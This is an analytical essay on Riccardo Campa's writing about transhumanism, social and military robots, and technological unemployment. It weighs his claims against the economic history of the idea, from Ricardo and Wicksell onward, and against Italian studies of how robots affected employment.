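# Riccardo Campa on robots, automation and technological unemployment

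## Campa's books, his transhumanism and his work on social and military robots

Riccardo Campa is an Italian sociologist and philosopher, and a professor of the sociology of science and technology at the Jagiellonian University in Krakow. He founded the Italian Transhumanist Association and was its honorary president by the time Beninati (2015) interviewed him. He has been a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), whose *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published several of his English articles on robots. He argues that robots and artificial intelligence can cause lasting unemployment, and that governments should share out the income these machines produce instead of banning the machines.

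Technological unemployment is job loss that occurs when machines or methods need less labour. Economists dispute whether it can last and spread through a whole economy. A basic income is a regular payment to every citizen with no work requirement. Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits.

Campa studied electronics before he turned to sociology. In the preface to *Still Think Robots Can't Do Your Job?* (2018), he describes a summer job in an Italian factory in the 1980s, when he was sixteen. The company brought in a computerised scale that could do the work of his whole team. He overheard that the managers had nobody to run it, skipped his meal to read the manual, and offered himself as its supervisor. He got the post, but his friends lost their jobs, and some of them went a long time without work. He writes that the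 machine would have needed only one supervisor even if all of them had read the manual. One workplace, remembered after more than thirty years, can't show what happened to employment in the wider economy. But Campa uses the same reasoning in the book's second chapter, where he argues that teaching more science and engineering won't prevent mass unemployment, because the new machines can do educated work too.

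### The main works

Campa's earliest relevant work is "Transumanesimo", a six-page essay published in 2006 in the Italian socialist review *Mondoperaio*. His book on transhumanism, *Mutare o perire* ("Change or Perish"), followed in 2010. In February 2014 he published two articles in the same issue of the IEET's journal. "Workers and Automata" looks for a link between automation and unemployment in Italy, and "Technological Growth and Unemployment" sets out four possible futures.

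Campa's two 2014 articles became the chapters on workers and citizens in *Humans and Automata* (2015), with light changes and new titles. The other chapters deal with engineers, the ethics of robots, and soldiers. His next book, *La società degli automi* ("The Society of Automata"), is in Italian and covers some of the same ground, with more about Italy. Campa says it quickly became a bestseller there. The 2018 collection reprints the two 2014 articles as chapters four and five. Its third chapter is a 2016 review of writing on social robots, its sixth a 2008 article on pure science, and its seventh a review of a book on serendipity by the sociologists Robert K. Merton and Elinor Barber. Campa's argument about jobs in English therefore rests on less separate work than the number of titles suggests. It consists of the two 2014 articles, a history of the idea of technological unemployment, and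 a reply to a 2013 forecast by the McKinsey Global Institute.

In the preface to *Humans and Automata*, Campa says that a sociologist can judge, as an engineer would, whether a given means will reach a given goal in a given situation, without saying which goals people ought to have. He illustrates this with an Italian proverb, that you can't have a full bottle and a drunk wife. The sociologist can tell the husband that he can't both hand over the champagne and save the money, but not which to choose. Campa adds that Max Weber, whom sociologists usually cite for the rule of neutrality, meant it mainly for the lecture room and left scholars free to discuss what to do in books. A year later, in *Roboty społeczne i praca socjalna*, a Polish article for social workers, Campa (2016) cited Weber for the stricter view that it isn't the sociologist's task to say whether we like what is happening.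 He thought such judgements especially futile about automation. His books on work don't follow this stricter view, and the 2018 collection recommends a basic income outright.

### *Mutare o perire* and the choice between changing and perishing

According to IEET's *Campa Publishes Book on Transhumanism in Italian* (2010), *Mutare o perire* was the first monograph on transhumanism published in Italy. Campa argues that humans are the product of continual evolution, so they have no fixed nature for technology to violate. Biomedicine, robotics and artificial intelligence now let people direct that change themselves, which he calls self-directed evolution. He argues that refusing is also a decision, and the "perish" of the title refers to its result, which is that people go on ageing and dying as before.

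His opponents are the bioconservatives, people who want to restrict technologies that would alter human beings. In the middle part of the book, Campa discusses critics of transhumanism one at a time: the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, the Catholic hierarchy and the philosopher Paolo Rossi. In the last part, he argues for the movement and includes a manifesto of the Italian transhumanists. He also calls there for the widest possible access to the technologies, and he later extends this concern with distribution to the income from robots.

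Campa defines "transhuman" very broadly. He told Beninati that vaccines, spectacles, bypasses and food supplements all strengthen the body, so advanced countries already have more transhumans than humans. If he is right, hardly anyone is a consistent bioconservative. But if nearly everyone accepts spectacles, the dispute is about other technologies, and accepting spectacles doesn't commit anyone to accepting the upload of a mind into a computer. Campa answers that any threshold between human and posthuman is a convention. That may be true, but people often draw and defend conventional lines, such as the age of majority.

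In that interview, he makes two arguments for much longer lives sound stronger than they are. He says that neither side of the abortion debate can coherently object, because pro-life people should welcome longer life and pro-choice people should respect the choice of it. But someone can believe that nobody may deliberately end a life without believing that everyone should extend theirs indefinitely. On overpopulation, he says that if couples have as many children as now, living to three or four hundred would leave the demographic balance unchanged. But with a constant number of births a year, population settles at births multiplied by average lifespan, so going from 80 years to 320 would make it four times as large. Low birth rates in rich countries would eventually bring the total down, but from a much higher level.

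In her review, Macelloni (2012), a philosopher at the University of Padua, called the book probably the best guide to transhumanist thought then available, and credited Campa with avoiding the science-fiction tone common in such writing. Her objection is that transhumanism risks losing sight of what is human. She writes that only humans, of all animals, can go beyond their limits and can also choose not to. She thinks human life has a gratuitous element that serves no function and doesn't aim at perfection, and that keeping it may mean stopping just before the limit.

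This bears on the dilemma in the title, which leaves out people who could change but choose not to. Campa partly replies in his remarks to Beninati. He says nobody would force abstainers to join, but he also says that freedom is proportional to power, and invites the reader to guess what happens to a country that chooses to "stay human" next to one that doesn't. On that view, people could still make the choice Macelloni values, but they would lose a great deal by making it. This seems to me more a warning that abstainers will lose than an argument that they are wrong.

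In *Transumanesimo e religioni*, the newest statement of his position, Campa (2026) describes transhumanism as a cultural movement that promotes science and technology to overcome some human biological limits, such as ageing, illness and reduced physical or mental capacities. He stresses that the founding documents of the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's umbrella body, call for radical life extension, not immortality. He also complains that both sides resort to caricature, for example when transhumanists habitually dismiss critics as "neo-Luddites" or "bioconservatives". The word "bioconservatives" appears in a chapter title of *Mutare o perire*.

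Most of the article concerns religion. In the association's 2007 survey, 64% of respondents called themselves secular or atheist and 31% religious or spiritual, up from 26% in 2003. Only a fifth of the members who received the questionnaire returned it, and a 2012 survey by another group, the Terasem Movement Foundation, found that 81.4% were non-religious. The figures show that religious transhumanists existed, which is Campa's main point, but are too limited to establish their share of the movement. He warns that the figures may not describe the movement today, and that he writes as an insider.

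### Conscious machines and pure science

In *Pure Science and the Posthuman Future*, Campa (2008) asks whether transhumanism has any room for knowledge for its own sake. Transhumanists who value science only because it may keep them alive treat it as a tool. Campa contrasts this attitude with what Merton called disinterestedness, the norm that scientists should put truth before other interests when the two conflict. He bases his discussion on interviews that the journalist John Horgan published in *The End of Science*.

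The argument begins with the limits of the human brain. The linguist Noam Chomsky divides scientific questions into problems, which humans can answer, and mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn a maze that requires a left turn at every second fork, but not at every prime-numbered fork, and some questions are presumably beyond humans in the same way. A mind built differently might be able to answer them. Stephen Hawking suggested in 1980 that computers might reach a final theory of physics on their own. The artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky expected smarter machines to carry on science after humans reach their limits, starting by trying to understand themselves. When Horgan objected that this would be the machines' science and not ours, Minsky called him a racist.

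Campa leaves open whether such machines would want to know things. The roboticist Hans Moravec hoped that our "nonbiological descendants" would pursue basic knowledge, but he saw science as a by-product of competition and doubted that anyone can predict the desires of a mind so much larger than ours. Edward Fredkin, a pioneer of digital physics, expected intelligent machines to stop competing, since they can all learn what any one of them learns. Campa says that his small sample doesn't represent the transhumanist movement.

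Merton's own definition of disinterestedness makes the hope look weaker. He describes it as a way the institution of science controls scientists' mixed motives, so even a very intelligent machine might lack it outside such an institution. Campa's practical conclusion is about human scientists, who already have a duty to update their knowledge. He wants to add a duty to upgrade their brains, through drugs, gene therapy or implants, so that they don't lose their mental powers just as they gain experience.

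Campa told Beninati that machines might become conscious by design or by accident. In the first case, researchers work out what consciousness is and build it, and the same knowledge would let people move their own minds into machines. In the second, engineers keep adding memory and computing power until consciousness appears without anyone knowing how. He considers the second case the worst, because the machines might be hostile, friendly or uninterested in us. In the 2018 preface, he uses the history of invention to support the possibility of an accident. Heron of Alexandria and other ancient engineers built automata, although some Marxists hold that inventions arise from economic need and that a slave society with cheap labour would therefore not develop automation.

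The example shows that people invent things their economy doesn't require. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a machine could develop a mind by accident, because Heron built his automata deliberately. Campa calls machine consciousness a working hypothesis, thinks the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predicted dates are too optimistic, and says he is agnostic about the Singularity, the point at which Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge.

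### Social robots and why engineers might need sociologists

A social robot is a machine that has a body, acts on its own and deals with people on an emotional level. Examples are Sony's robot dog AIBO and Paro, a robot seal for therapy. *The Rise of Social Robots* (Campa, 2016) extends a section of *Humans and Automata* on how engineers came to build them. Older research dealt with navigation (getting a robot from one place to another) and manipulation (controlling an arm). Safety was simple because factories kept robots and people apart. Robots that work in museums, stations and homes can't be kept apart from people, so their designers have to know how people behave.

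Designers use two tools for this, both borrowed from work on computer interfaces. A scenario is a short story in which one or more actors use the objects around them to pursue goals. A persona is the actor in the story, an invented but specific user with an age, a job and a level of education. Designers use personas to avoid designing for an "average user" who doesn't exist, and they often write several to cover the range of people they expect.

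Campa's main example is the Interactive Urban Robot, which finds its way through a crowded city using only what passers-by tell it. Its researchers, Złotowski, Weiss and Tscheligi, recorded the age range, profession, education and language skills of pedestrians. They also asked participants why they had approached one person and not another. Whether the person was local was among the most important factors in a successful exchange.

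From this Campa concludes that engineers will need trained sociologists and psychologists to write personas and scenarios and to "teach" humanoid robots how to behave. The example shows that the work requires demographic data and interviews, which are a sociologist's methods, but it is less clear that it requires sociologists. Campa is a sociologist himself and has some interest in concluding that it does. His complaint that the two professions don't read each other is easier to accept. He took it up again in *Social Robots* (2020), starting from C. P. Snow's lecture on the "two cultures" of science and the humanities.

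The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that robot pets are unethical because owners benefit only by deluding themselves about what the machine is. Russell Blackford replied that people indulge in a little false sentiment every day and remain honest. Campa suggests dementia care as one fair exception, since the priority there is to engage and calm patients, not to give them an accurate picture of the world. That may be right, but the case differs from Sparrow's because patients may be deceived by the carers they depend on rather than by themselves.

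Elderly care also differs from the factory of Campa's youth. He attributes the spread of care robots to ageing populations that need more carers, so at least some of these robots would fill a shortage rather than take someone's job.

### Military robots

The last chapter of *Humans and Automata* is about soldiers, and *De Bello Robotico* (Campa, 2019) covers the same topics under nearly the same headings. Campa writes about unmanned systems, which are weapons with no human on board that an operator steers from a distance or that make some decisions on their own. He accepts many of their uses. He considers robots that clear mines or fetch the wounded to be doing humanitarian work. The number of ground robots on bomb disposal in Iraq and Afghanistan rose from 162 in 2004 to 5,800 in 2008.

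Campa collects objections to armed robots from other writers. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey warns that enemies and terrorists will copy them cheaply, and that no sensor can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. The journalist Andrew Brown points out that one can reprogram or destroy a robot that commits a massacre but can't put it on trial, which might leave war crimes without criminals. P. W. Singer, who writes on military technology, and Lawrence Korb, a former US assistant secretary of defence, fear that leaders will start more wars when they risk no soldiers. Meanwhile, the public watches drone footage as entertainment. Singer adds that a rescue loses much of its moral worth when it requires no sacrifice from the rescuer.

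The article describes what Campa calls the paradox of controlled autonomy. Armies build a machine to do what humans can't, and then expect humans to make the final decisions. Each exception to human control seems sensible by itself, but together the exceptions leave little control. One operator can supervise many robots only if each does more on its own. An enemy who jams the radio link would disable any robot that has to wait for permission. And a robot can locate a gunman and return fire before a human operator has noticed the shot.

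Campa's example is the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In his account, the ship's Aegis computer labelled the plane an assumed enemy, and none of the eighteen sailors and officers in command would contradict it. The US Navy's inquiry concluded instead that Aegis had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, and that the crew misread the data under stress. By that account, the case is a poor illustration of blind trust in computers, but it supports Campa's later claim that human control is no guarantee against error.

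Campa is firm that a ban on military robots won't work. He compares the arms race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police offer two suspects the same deal. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the other serves ten years. If both stay silent, each serves six months, and if both betray, each serves five years. Each suspect serves less time by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve five years instead of six months. States that distrust each other will arm for the same reason, and agreement is even harder among many states. Campa thinks a treaty on use is possible, under which states would own the weapons but refrain from using them, as the powers of the Second World War did with nerve gas.

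Campa's argument has a gap, because a state that promises not to use a weapon can also gain by cheating, so the dilemma as he states it would rule out his own treaty as well as the ban. Fear of retaliation can make states keep such promises, because states meet again and the prisoners in the story don't. But then it might also make them obey a ban. Campa says that states may accept not using chemical and biological weapons but not giving them up, yet the conventions of 1972 and 1993 forbid most states to possess either. The difficulty of inspection would be a better argument for his conclusion. The difference between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may lie in its software, which inspectors would find much harder to check than a stock of gas.

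Campa is pragmatic about errors. Humans also kill civilians, often on purpose, and they torture prisoners, which no machine does out of cruelty. He would therefore choose whichever of human, machine or mixed control causes the fewest casualties, and keep the power to shut the machine down if things go badly wrong. "Only experience, and statistics, will tell," he writes. But a system's record in one setting may be a poor guide to how it will perform in another. By his own account, Aegis was built to fight Soviet bombers over the North Atlantic but was later used in peacetime, under a sky full of airliners.

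His answer to Singer and Korb is less convincing. He agrees that leaders may start wars for bad reasons, and hopes that violent footage will turn the public against such wars by showing what war is. But a few pages earlier he reports that the US authorities release images that serve propaganda and censor those of dead American soldiers. He is more convincing about alarmism. When Fox reported that the Pentagon was developing robots that feed on corpses, the machine's makers replied that it burned only plants for fuel, but parts of the press went on repeating the story. Campa thinks a war between humans and robots is unlikely this century.

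## History and Italian census figures as evidence that machines cost jobs

In *Technological Unemployment* (2018), Campa traces the idea of technological unemployment from the seventeenth century to the present. He starts from the fact, which few economists would contest, that machines can put one person, a whole factory or even a whole sector out of work. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. Economists disagree about whether displaced workers find jobs elsewhere in the economy, how soon, and at what pay. Campa accepts that permanent mass unemployment hasn't happened so far.

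### From the Luddites to Wicksell

Workers across much of Europe rioted against the ribbon loom in the seventeenth century. In the early nineteenth century, the English workers known as Luddites smashed power looms, and the government made this a capital crime. Campa follows the historian David Noble, who thinks the Luddites broke machines because the alternatives were to starve or to attack the owners, not because they opposed machines as such. Economists now use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief, which they consider mistaken, that new technology causes lasting unemployment.

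Their main argument against it is what Marx called the theory of compensation, which holds that new jobs elsewhere in the economy replace those lost to machines. On this view, building the machines creates jobs. Cheaper production also lowers prices, so people buy more and firms hire to meet the demand. Finally, employers save on wages and spend the savings, which creates work for the people who make what the employers buy.

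David Ricardo gave one of the first clear statements of this theory, but he retracted it in 1821, in the third edition of his *Principles*. He now thought that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers", because a machine can keep up the owner's profit while total output falls, and wages come out of total output. John Stuart Mill conceded in 1848 that workers could suffer for a time, but he thought machinery was unlikely to reduce employment in a rich country. Marx mocked economists for consoling workers that their suffering was temporary and that machinery took over an industry only gradually, since a gradual takeover makes the suffering last for years.

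The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell gave the answer that most economists came to accept. Displaced workers compete for jobs and push wages down, and at lower wages the firms without the machine find it worth hiring more people. Wicksell worked this out for farmland. Suppose *m* acres use the old method with *x* workers each, and *n* acres use the new one with *y* workers each. Total output is *m*f(*x*) + *n*φ(*y*), where f and φ give the output of an acre under each method. The number of acres (*m* + *n*) and of workers (*mx* + *ny*) is fixed. Output is greatest when two conditions hold:

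f′(*x*) = φ′(*y*) and f(*x*) − *x*f′(*x*) = φ(*y*) − *y*φ′(*y*)

Under the first condition, the last worker adds the same amount whichever method the farm uses, so wages are equal. Under the second, an acre earns the same rent either way.

In an invented example, ten identical farms employ ten workers each. On every farm the first worker adds goods worth 29 euros a day, the second 28, and so on down to the tenth, who adds 20. Farms hire as long as the next worker adds at least the daily wage of 20 euros. Five farms then buy a machine that produces 57 euros' worth of goods a day by itself, after its own costs, but reduces what workers add to 23 euros for the first, 22 for the second, and so on down to 20 for the fourth. These farms keep only four workers each, so thirty people lose their jobs and offer to work for less. When the wage falls to 17 euros, the farms without machines employ thirteen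 people each and the farms with machines seven, so all one hundred people have work again.

| Invented example, euros a day | Wage | People in work | Total output | Paid in wages | Left for owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the machines | 20 | 100 | 2,450 | 2,000 | 450 |
| Five farms mechanise, wage still 20 | 20 | 70 | 1,940 | 1,400 | 540 |
| Wage falls to 17 | 17 | 100 | 2,480 | 1,700 | 780 |

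Output falls at first, as Ricardo feared, but it ends slightly higher than it began because the displaced workers are producing again. At a wage of 17, farms with and without the machine both earn their owners 78 euros, so no other farm buys it. If a law held the wage at 20, the thirty displaced workers would stay out of work. A farm with the machine would then earn 63 euros and one without it only 45, so the other five farms would mechanise too. Wicksell therefore attributes lasting unemployment to a wage that can't fall rather than to the machine.

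### Keynes, the 1980s and Campa's dilemma

The crash of 1929 revived the controversy, which the economist Joseph Schumpeter later pronounced "dead and buried". In 1930 John Maynard Keynes called technological unemployment a new disease, though Campa remarks that Ricardo and Marx had already discussed it. Keynes thought people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he considered this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected a fifteen-hour working week within a hundred years. In the same year Paul Douglas argued that lower costs would reabsorb workers automatically, and in 1931 Alvin Hansen replied that this was the old fallacy of compensation theory. In 1976 Adolph Lowe granted that labour-saving machines cause unemployment at first and that compensation is possible given enough time, but he doubted that a free market has any mechanism to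 ensure it happens quickly.

Campa dates a new period of denial of technological unemployment to the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. His example is a 1986 article by Rodney Mabry and Arthur Sharplin, which responded to a forecast that robots would eliminate about 100,000 jobs in the United States by 1990. They argued that any long-run unemployment would be voluntary, in the form of shorter working weeks and fewer earners per family. Campa grants that jobs remained afterwards, but he attributes this to flexible wages and insecure contracts. Alarm returned with books such as Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995), and again after the 2008 financial crisis, when it came mostly from engineers and computer scientists.

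The long record favours the economists. Autor (2015) points out in *Why are there still so many jobs* that the share of Americans in work rose during the twentieth century even as women moved into paid jobs, and that unemployment shows no long-run increase. Campa replies that markets alone didn't produce this result. Unions and governments roughly halved working hours and brought in pensions and paid leave, and states created millions of public jobs. He also counts wars and the American prison population among the things that kept unemployment down. This is a fair correction, but he doesn't measure how much any of it contributed. The alarm about machines has also returned repeatedly without mass unemployment following, which is at least as good evidence for compensation theory as against it.

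Campa accepts much of Wicksell's argument and considers who bears the losses. If the government sets a floor under wages, the result is technological unemployment. If it lets wages fall, displaced workers find jobs but earn less, which Campa calls "technological impoverishment". He finds it paradoxical that people should have to choose between the two when machines could make everyone better off. The same problem appears in the example of the invented farms, where workers lose 300 euros a day and owners gain 330. The owners could compensate the workers fully and still keep 30, but nothing in the market makes them do it.

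The dilemma is less general than Campa suggests. Wicksell held that wages must fall as long as the new method yields less per estate than the old one, a condition Campa quotes but leaves out of his conclusion. A machine that increases what each worker can add to output would raise wages, and the example also omits cheaper goods and new industries. As evidence of impoverishment, Campa cites a newspaper report that the median American man in full-time work earned $50,383 in 2014, down from $53,294 in 1973, adjusted for inflation. He concludes that workers on average earn less than their fathers or grandfathers did. But the figure covers only men, and women's full-time earnings rose over the same years. It also doesn't separate the effect of machines from that of imports or weaker unions.

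### The Italian census figures

Italy looks like a good place to test whether automation reduces employment. When Campa wrote *Workers and Automata* (2014), Italy ranked second in Europe and fourth in the world for robot density, with over 100 robots for every 10,000 industrial workers. It also had the highest youth unemployment in the G7. A robot bought in 2007 could cost a quarter of what a comparable one had cost in 1990.

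Campa uses the censuses of industry and services by ISTAT, Italy's national statistics institute. Between 1981 and 2001, the number of manufacturing workers fell, even though the total number of workers grew and industrial output rose in both decades. Manufacturing lost about a million more workers between 2001 and 2011. According to compensation theory, some of these people should have found work building machines, but machinery makers added only 6,150 workers in those ten years. Employment in computer and electronics manufacturing fell even though the number of firms rose.

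Campa takes his explanation from the Italian sociologist Luciano Gallino. Gallino argued that a firm can use new technology to expand output with the same staff as long as it can sell more, but uses it to cut staff once its markets stop growing. In the past, some of those workers could find jobs making the new equipment. Gallino thought that "recursive automation", in which machines make the machines, was closing off that option.

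The figure of 6,150 is good evidence against the simplest form of compensation theory, in which factory workers become robot builders. It is weaker evidence for recursive automation. Campa says that Italy imports much of its digital technology, so some of the jobs in making it would be in other countries' censuses. Workers can also move into services, where most of the employment growth occurred. According to Paba, Solinas and colleagues (2020), in *Robots, Trade and Employment in Italian Local Labour Systems*, manufacturing lost 1.5 million workers, or 28%, from 1991 to 2011, while total employment rose by 1.9 million, or nearly 11%. Manufacturing lost 1.1 million of those workers after 2001, which they attribute mainly to the recession at the end of that decade. Over roughly the same period, the share of Italian imports coming from the main low-wage countries rose from 4% to 16%.

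Robots, cheap imports and a recession all arrived together, so a national total can't separate their effects. Campa warns that correlation doesn't establish causation, but a few pages later he writes that "all empirical evidence" shows technological unemployment to be "more than a hypothesis". The pages between offer mostly Gallino's reasoning and more national totals, such as Italian output doubling in thirty years while the number of workers grew by 2.1%. In the preface to his 2018 collection, Campa is more careful and calls automation "at least" a contributory cause.

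Campa's criticism of official forecasts is stronger. In 2011 the Italian labour ministry estimated that the country would need 1.8 million more immigrant workers by 2020. Campa objects that one can't estimate the number of future jobs from expected output without allowing for automation's effect on productivity. He is right, though the size of the error depends on how fast the machines spread. To judge that speed, he relies partly on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace nearly all human labour by mid-century.

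### Separating robots from imports and recession

Several Italian studies have since tried to isolate the effect of robots. They lack robot counts for individual towns, so they estimate each area's exposure from its industries. If carmakers across Italy bought many robots, a town with many car workers counts as highly exposed. But a booming firm may buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would hide any job losses. Dottori's Bank of Italy paper *Robots and employment* (2020) therefore predicts Italian robot use from the growth of robots in the same industries in eight other European countries. It also allows for trade with China and Eastern Europe and for investment in computers.

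Dottori finds no effect of robots on total employment across 784 local labour markets between 1991 and 2016. The effect on manufacturing jobs is negative but statistically weak. Taken at face value, it would account for about 17% of the decline, or very roughly 250,000 of the 1.5 million manufacturing jobs lost by 2011. Robots may well have helped to shrink Italian manufacturing, as Campa suspected, but most of the fall he cites had other causes.

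Paba and colleagues identify one of them, using the same censuses as Campa. They compare 686 local areas between 1991 and 2011 and find that net imports from Asia, above all from China, reduced local employment, but robots did not. In their fullest model, areas with more robots gained jobs, except those with heavy industry. This positive result deserves some caution because they do not correct for booming firms. Dottori's estimates were also more favourable to robots before he made that correction.

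A study of 377 local labour markets from 2011 to 2018 comes closer to testing recursive automation. In *Stop worrying and love the robot*, Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues (2021) compared what robots do with what people do in about 800 occupations. They classed 123 occupations, such as welding, as exposed, and eight as "robot operators", who design, install, maintain or run the machines. More robots had no measurable effect on local employment, unemployment or the share of people in exposed jobs. The share of robot operators grew by half on average in seven years, and grew most where firms adopted the most robots. So automation was still creating work around the machines, contrary to the strong form of Gallino's claim. But the group was small to begin with, and its growth doesn't show that people who lost factory jobs got this work.

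All three studies compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so they would miss an effect that hit the whole country evenly. They also measure only industrial robots, while Campa's "automation" includes computers. Bisio, Cuzzola and colleagues (2023), in *The dynamics of automation adoption*, use a wider definition and study individual firms. They use ISTAT records on about 180,000 importing firms between 2011 and 2019 to identify the year in which each firm made its largest purchase of automated equipment from abroad. They then compare its later growth with that of firms that never made such a purchase or had not yet made one.

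Five years after the purchase, the average adopter employed about 10% more people. But most adopters are small, and this average counts a workshop and a large factory equally. Staff grew by about 4% at firms with fewer than twenty employees and shrank by about 4% at those with fifty or more, though the authors warn that these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 10%. When they weight firms by size, adopters as a group lose about 4% of their jobs. Within broader industries, sub-sectors that bought more automation also had slower job growth.

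This is the best Italian evidence for Campa's view. It covers recent years and large employers, and it shows a net loss where the simple average shows a gain. It still isn't evidence of unemployment, because people who leave an automating firm may find work in another sector. Importing firms also employ only about 40% of the workforce.

A factory can shrink a good deal without dismissing anyone if it stops recruiting, so counts of dismissals miss young people who never get a factory job. Dottori followed manufacturing workers who were aged 22 to 41 in 1993 for the next 23 years. Those in industries with many robots worked slightly more than those in industries with few, by about four days a year. The adjustment fell on new workers. The share who started in manufacturing dropped from 24% to 16% between 1993 and 2016, and Dottori attributes about a fifth of the drop to robots. *Technology and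 precariousness*, an essay on Europe's middle class, describes a similar but wider pattern in which fewer people enter mid-skill occupations than retire from them.

For young people who do get hired, automation seems to go with steadier work. Battisti, Brunetti and colleagues (2024), in *Automation and young workers' job trajectories*, a paper from the public policy institute INAPP, tracked workers aged up to thirty between 2018 and mid-2023. Those who had worked at a firm that used robots or other automation were about 8% to 10% more likely to be employed. The period is a useful test of who keeps a job because it includes the end of Italy's pandemic ban on dismissals. But firms that can afford automation may be stronger anyway, or choose better applicants, and the researchers could control for only some of these differences.

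Dottori's data also give some support to technological impoverishment, although the amounts are small. Workers who stayed with their original firm earned a little more if their industry had many robots. Those who left manufacturing, mostly for services, worked fewer days and earned less in total than similar people from less automated industries. Bisio and colleagues find that average pay at adopting firms rose by about 6% in five years. The people whom automation pushed out lost income, as Campa says, but many of those who stayed gained, and his dilemma does not account for them.

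### Robot ethics and class

In *Workers and Automata*, Campa also asks why losses like these never counted as a moral problem. By the time he wrote, philosophers and engineers were holding conferences on the ethics of robots, or "roboethics". Yet robots had been replacing assembly-line workers since the 1970s, and Campa says the ruling classes had treated this as a technical matter. He argues that robots became an ethical question for all humanity only when they seemed able to make decisions and so to replace managers, doctors and teachers. Even craftsmen were at risk, since robots near Vietri, on the coast south of Naples, were copying the uneven brushstrokes of master potters so that no two tiles came out the same. Campa imagines Marx saying that the bourgeoisie had once again mistaken its own interests for universal ones.

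The charge has some merit as a comment on whose jobs get attention, but Campa's evidence for it is thin. The roboethics discussion he quotes from an Italian newspaper is about who is responsible when a robot that learns for itself injures someone. A welding robot that repeats a fixed program hardly raises that question, which explains the timing of the discussion more simply than class interest does. His own history of the idea also counts against the charge, since Ricardo, Mill and Keynes all treated the unemployment of ordinary workers as a serious public question long before any machine could threaten a manager's job.

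## Three futures Campa warns against: mass unemployment, a ban on robots and industrial decline

Even if Italian data can't settle whether automation causes lasting unemployment, Campa (2014) asks in *Technological Growth and Unemployment* what would follow if it did. He calls the link between technology and unemployment hypothetical and grants that earlier predictions of a jobless economy failed, but adds that this doesn't prove the next one will fail. He then assumes for the sake of argument that the economist Paul Krugman was right in 2013. Krugman had warned that artificial intelligence threatens educated workers too, so more education would no longer help as it had in earlier waves of mechanisation.

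### How Campa builds the scenarios

Scenario analysis means working out several possible futures from stated assumptions rather than predicting one. Campa complains that engineers who write about the future treat technology as the cause and society as the effect. He wants to allow for the reverse, because governments shape technology and a forecast can come true if powerful people believe it. He therefore begins with the attitudes of the ruling class, by which he means politicians, bankers, entrepreneurs, scientists and opinion leaders.

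Campa treats each of the rulers' attitudes as a yes or a no. They may favour technological growth or degrowth, by which he means a retreat from advanced technology and industry. They may keep the political and economic system or change it radically, which he defines as nationalising the central bank and giving all citizens ownership of the robotised industries. They may steer industry or let it develop by itself, and they may redistribute income or leave its distribution to the market. He also asks whether the rulers planned either of two outcomes, the end of work and the end of robots.

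| Scenario | Technology | System | Industrial policy | Income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned end of work | Growth | Unchanged | None | Left to the market |
| Planned end of robots | Degrowth | Radically changed | Deliberate retreat | Redistributed |
| Unplanned end of robots | Degrowth | Unchanged | None | Either |
| Planned end of work | Growth | Radically changed | Deliberate growth | Redistributed |

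Campa favours the planned end of work, in which citizens share the income from robots.

Four yes-or-no choices allow sixteen combinations, and the table uses only five of them. Campa says he won't explore them all, but the ones he omits include growth with redistribution under the existing system, which Krugman recommended. Campa's definition of radical change is also hard to apply to the planned end of robots, because a country that has abolished its robots has no robotised industries for citizens to own.

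### The unplanned end of work

Campa takes this scenario from Moravec (1993). In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected a new generation of general-purpose robots every decade. The first, between 2000 and 2010, would follow fixed programs in factories, warehouses and eventually homes. The second would learn from its mistakes. The third, in the 2020s, would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it, and the fourth, between 2030 and 2040, would reason as humans do.

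Moravec estimated that matching the human retina takes a billion calculations a second and matching the whole brain takes ten trillion. He then extended a trend in which computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years. Six years later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robot brains would begin to rival human intelligence in 2050. General-purpose household robots didn't arrive by 2010. He expected robots to acquire reasoning last, but reasoning in software has advanced faster than robots' handling of everyday objects. The scenario requires only that machines eventually do most jobs more cheaply than people, not that they do so by a particular date.

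Moravec thinks shorter working hours wouldn't solve the problem because the working day would have to fall almost to zero. Campa adds that governments can't oblige companies to pay people for doing nothing. Displaced workers would move into services and entertain one another, but services depend on customers who earn their money elsewhere. Factory workers pay barbers and musicians, who use the money to buy food and manufactured goods. Once robots run the factories and farms, the money spent on those goods no longer goes to workers who would spend it on services.

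Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an industry makes 100 units a month and sells them for one euro each. It pays 80 euros in wages and 20 in profits. All the wages return as sales, either directly or through the barbers and musicians workers pay, and the owners spend their 20 euros too. Robots then replace a quarter of the workers, so wages fall to 60 euros. If the owners still spend 20, the industry sells only 80 of its 100 units. It then cuts output to 80 units and wages in proportion, to 48 euros, but sells only 68 units. The decline continues until output settles at 50 units, with 30 euros in wages and the same 20 in profits as before.

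If the owners instead spend 40 euros a month on goods or new machines, sales stay at 100, their profits double and the slump disappears. Falling prices could also clear the warehouse. At 80 cents a unit, workers with 60 euros buy 75 units and owners with 20 euros buy the remaining 25, provided wages don't fall too. The displaced workers get no income in either case.

Moravec himself called the full warehouses a "ridiculous extreme". He pointed out that owners still collect profits under total automation and can spend them on services. He compared this to feudal society, in which a few landowners lived off the work of serfs and other people struggled to make a living by serving the landowners. Campa accepts this correction and describes the prospect for most people as a return to the Middle Ages. Most people would then work hard for a few rich customers, so "end of work" is a misleading name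 for an outcome closer to what Campa elsewhere calls technological impoverishment. Moravec thought voters wouldn't tolerate it, and Campa notes that a vote to change the system would lead to a different scenario.

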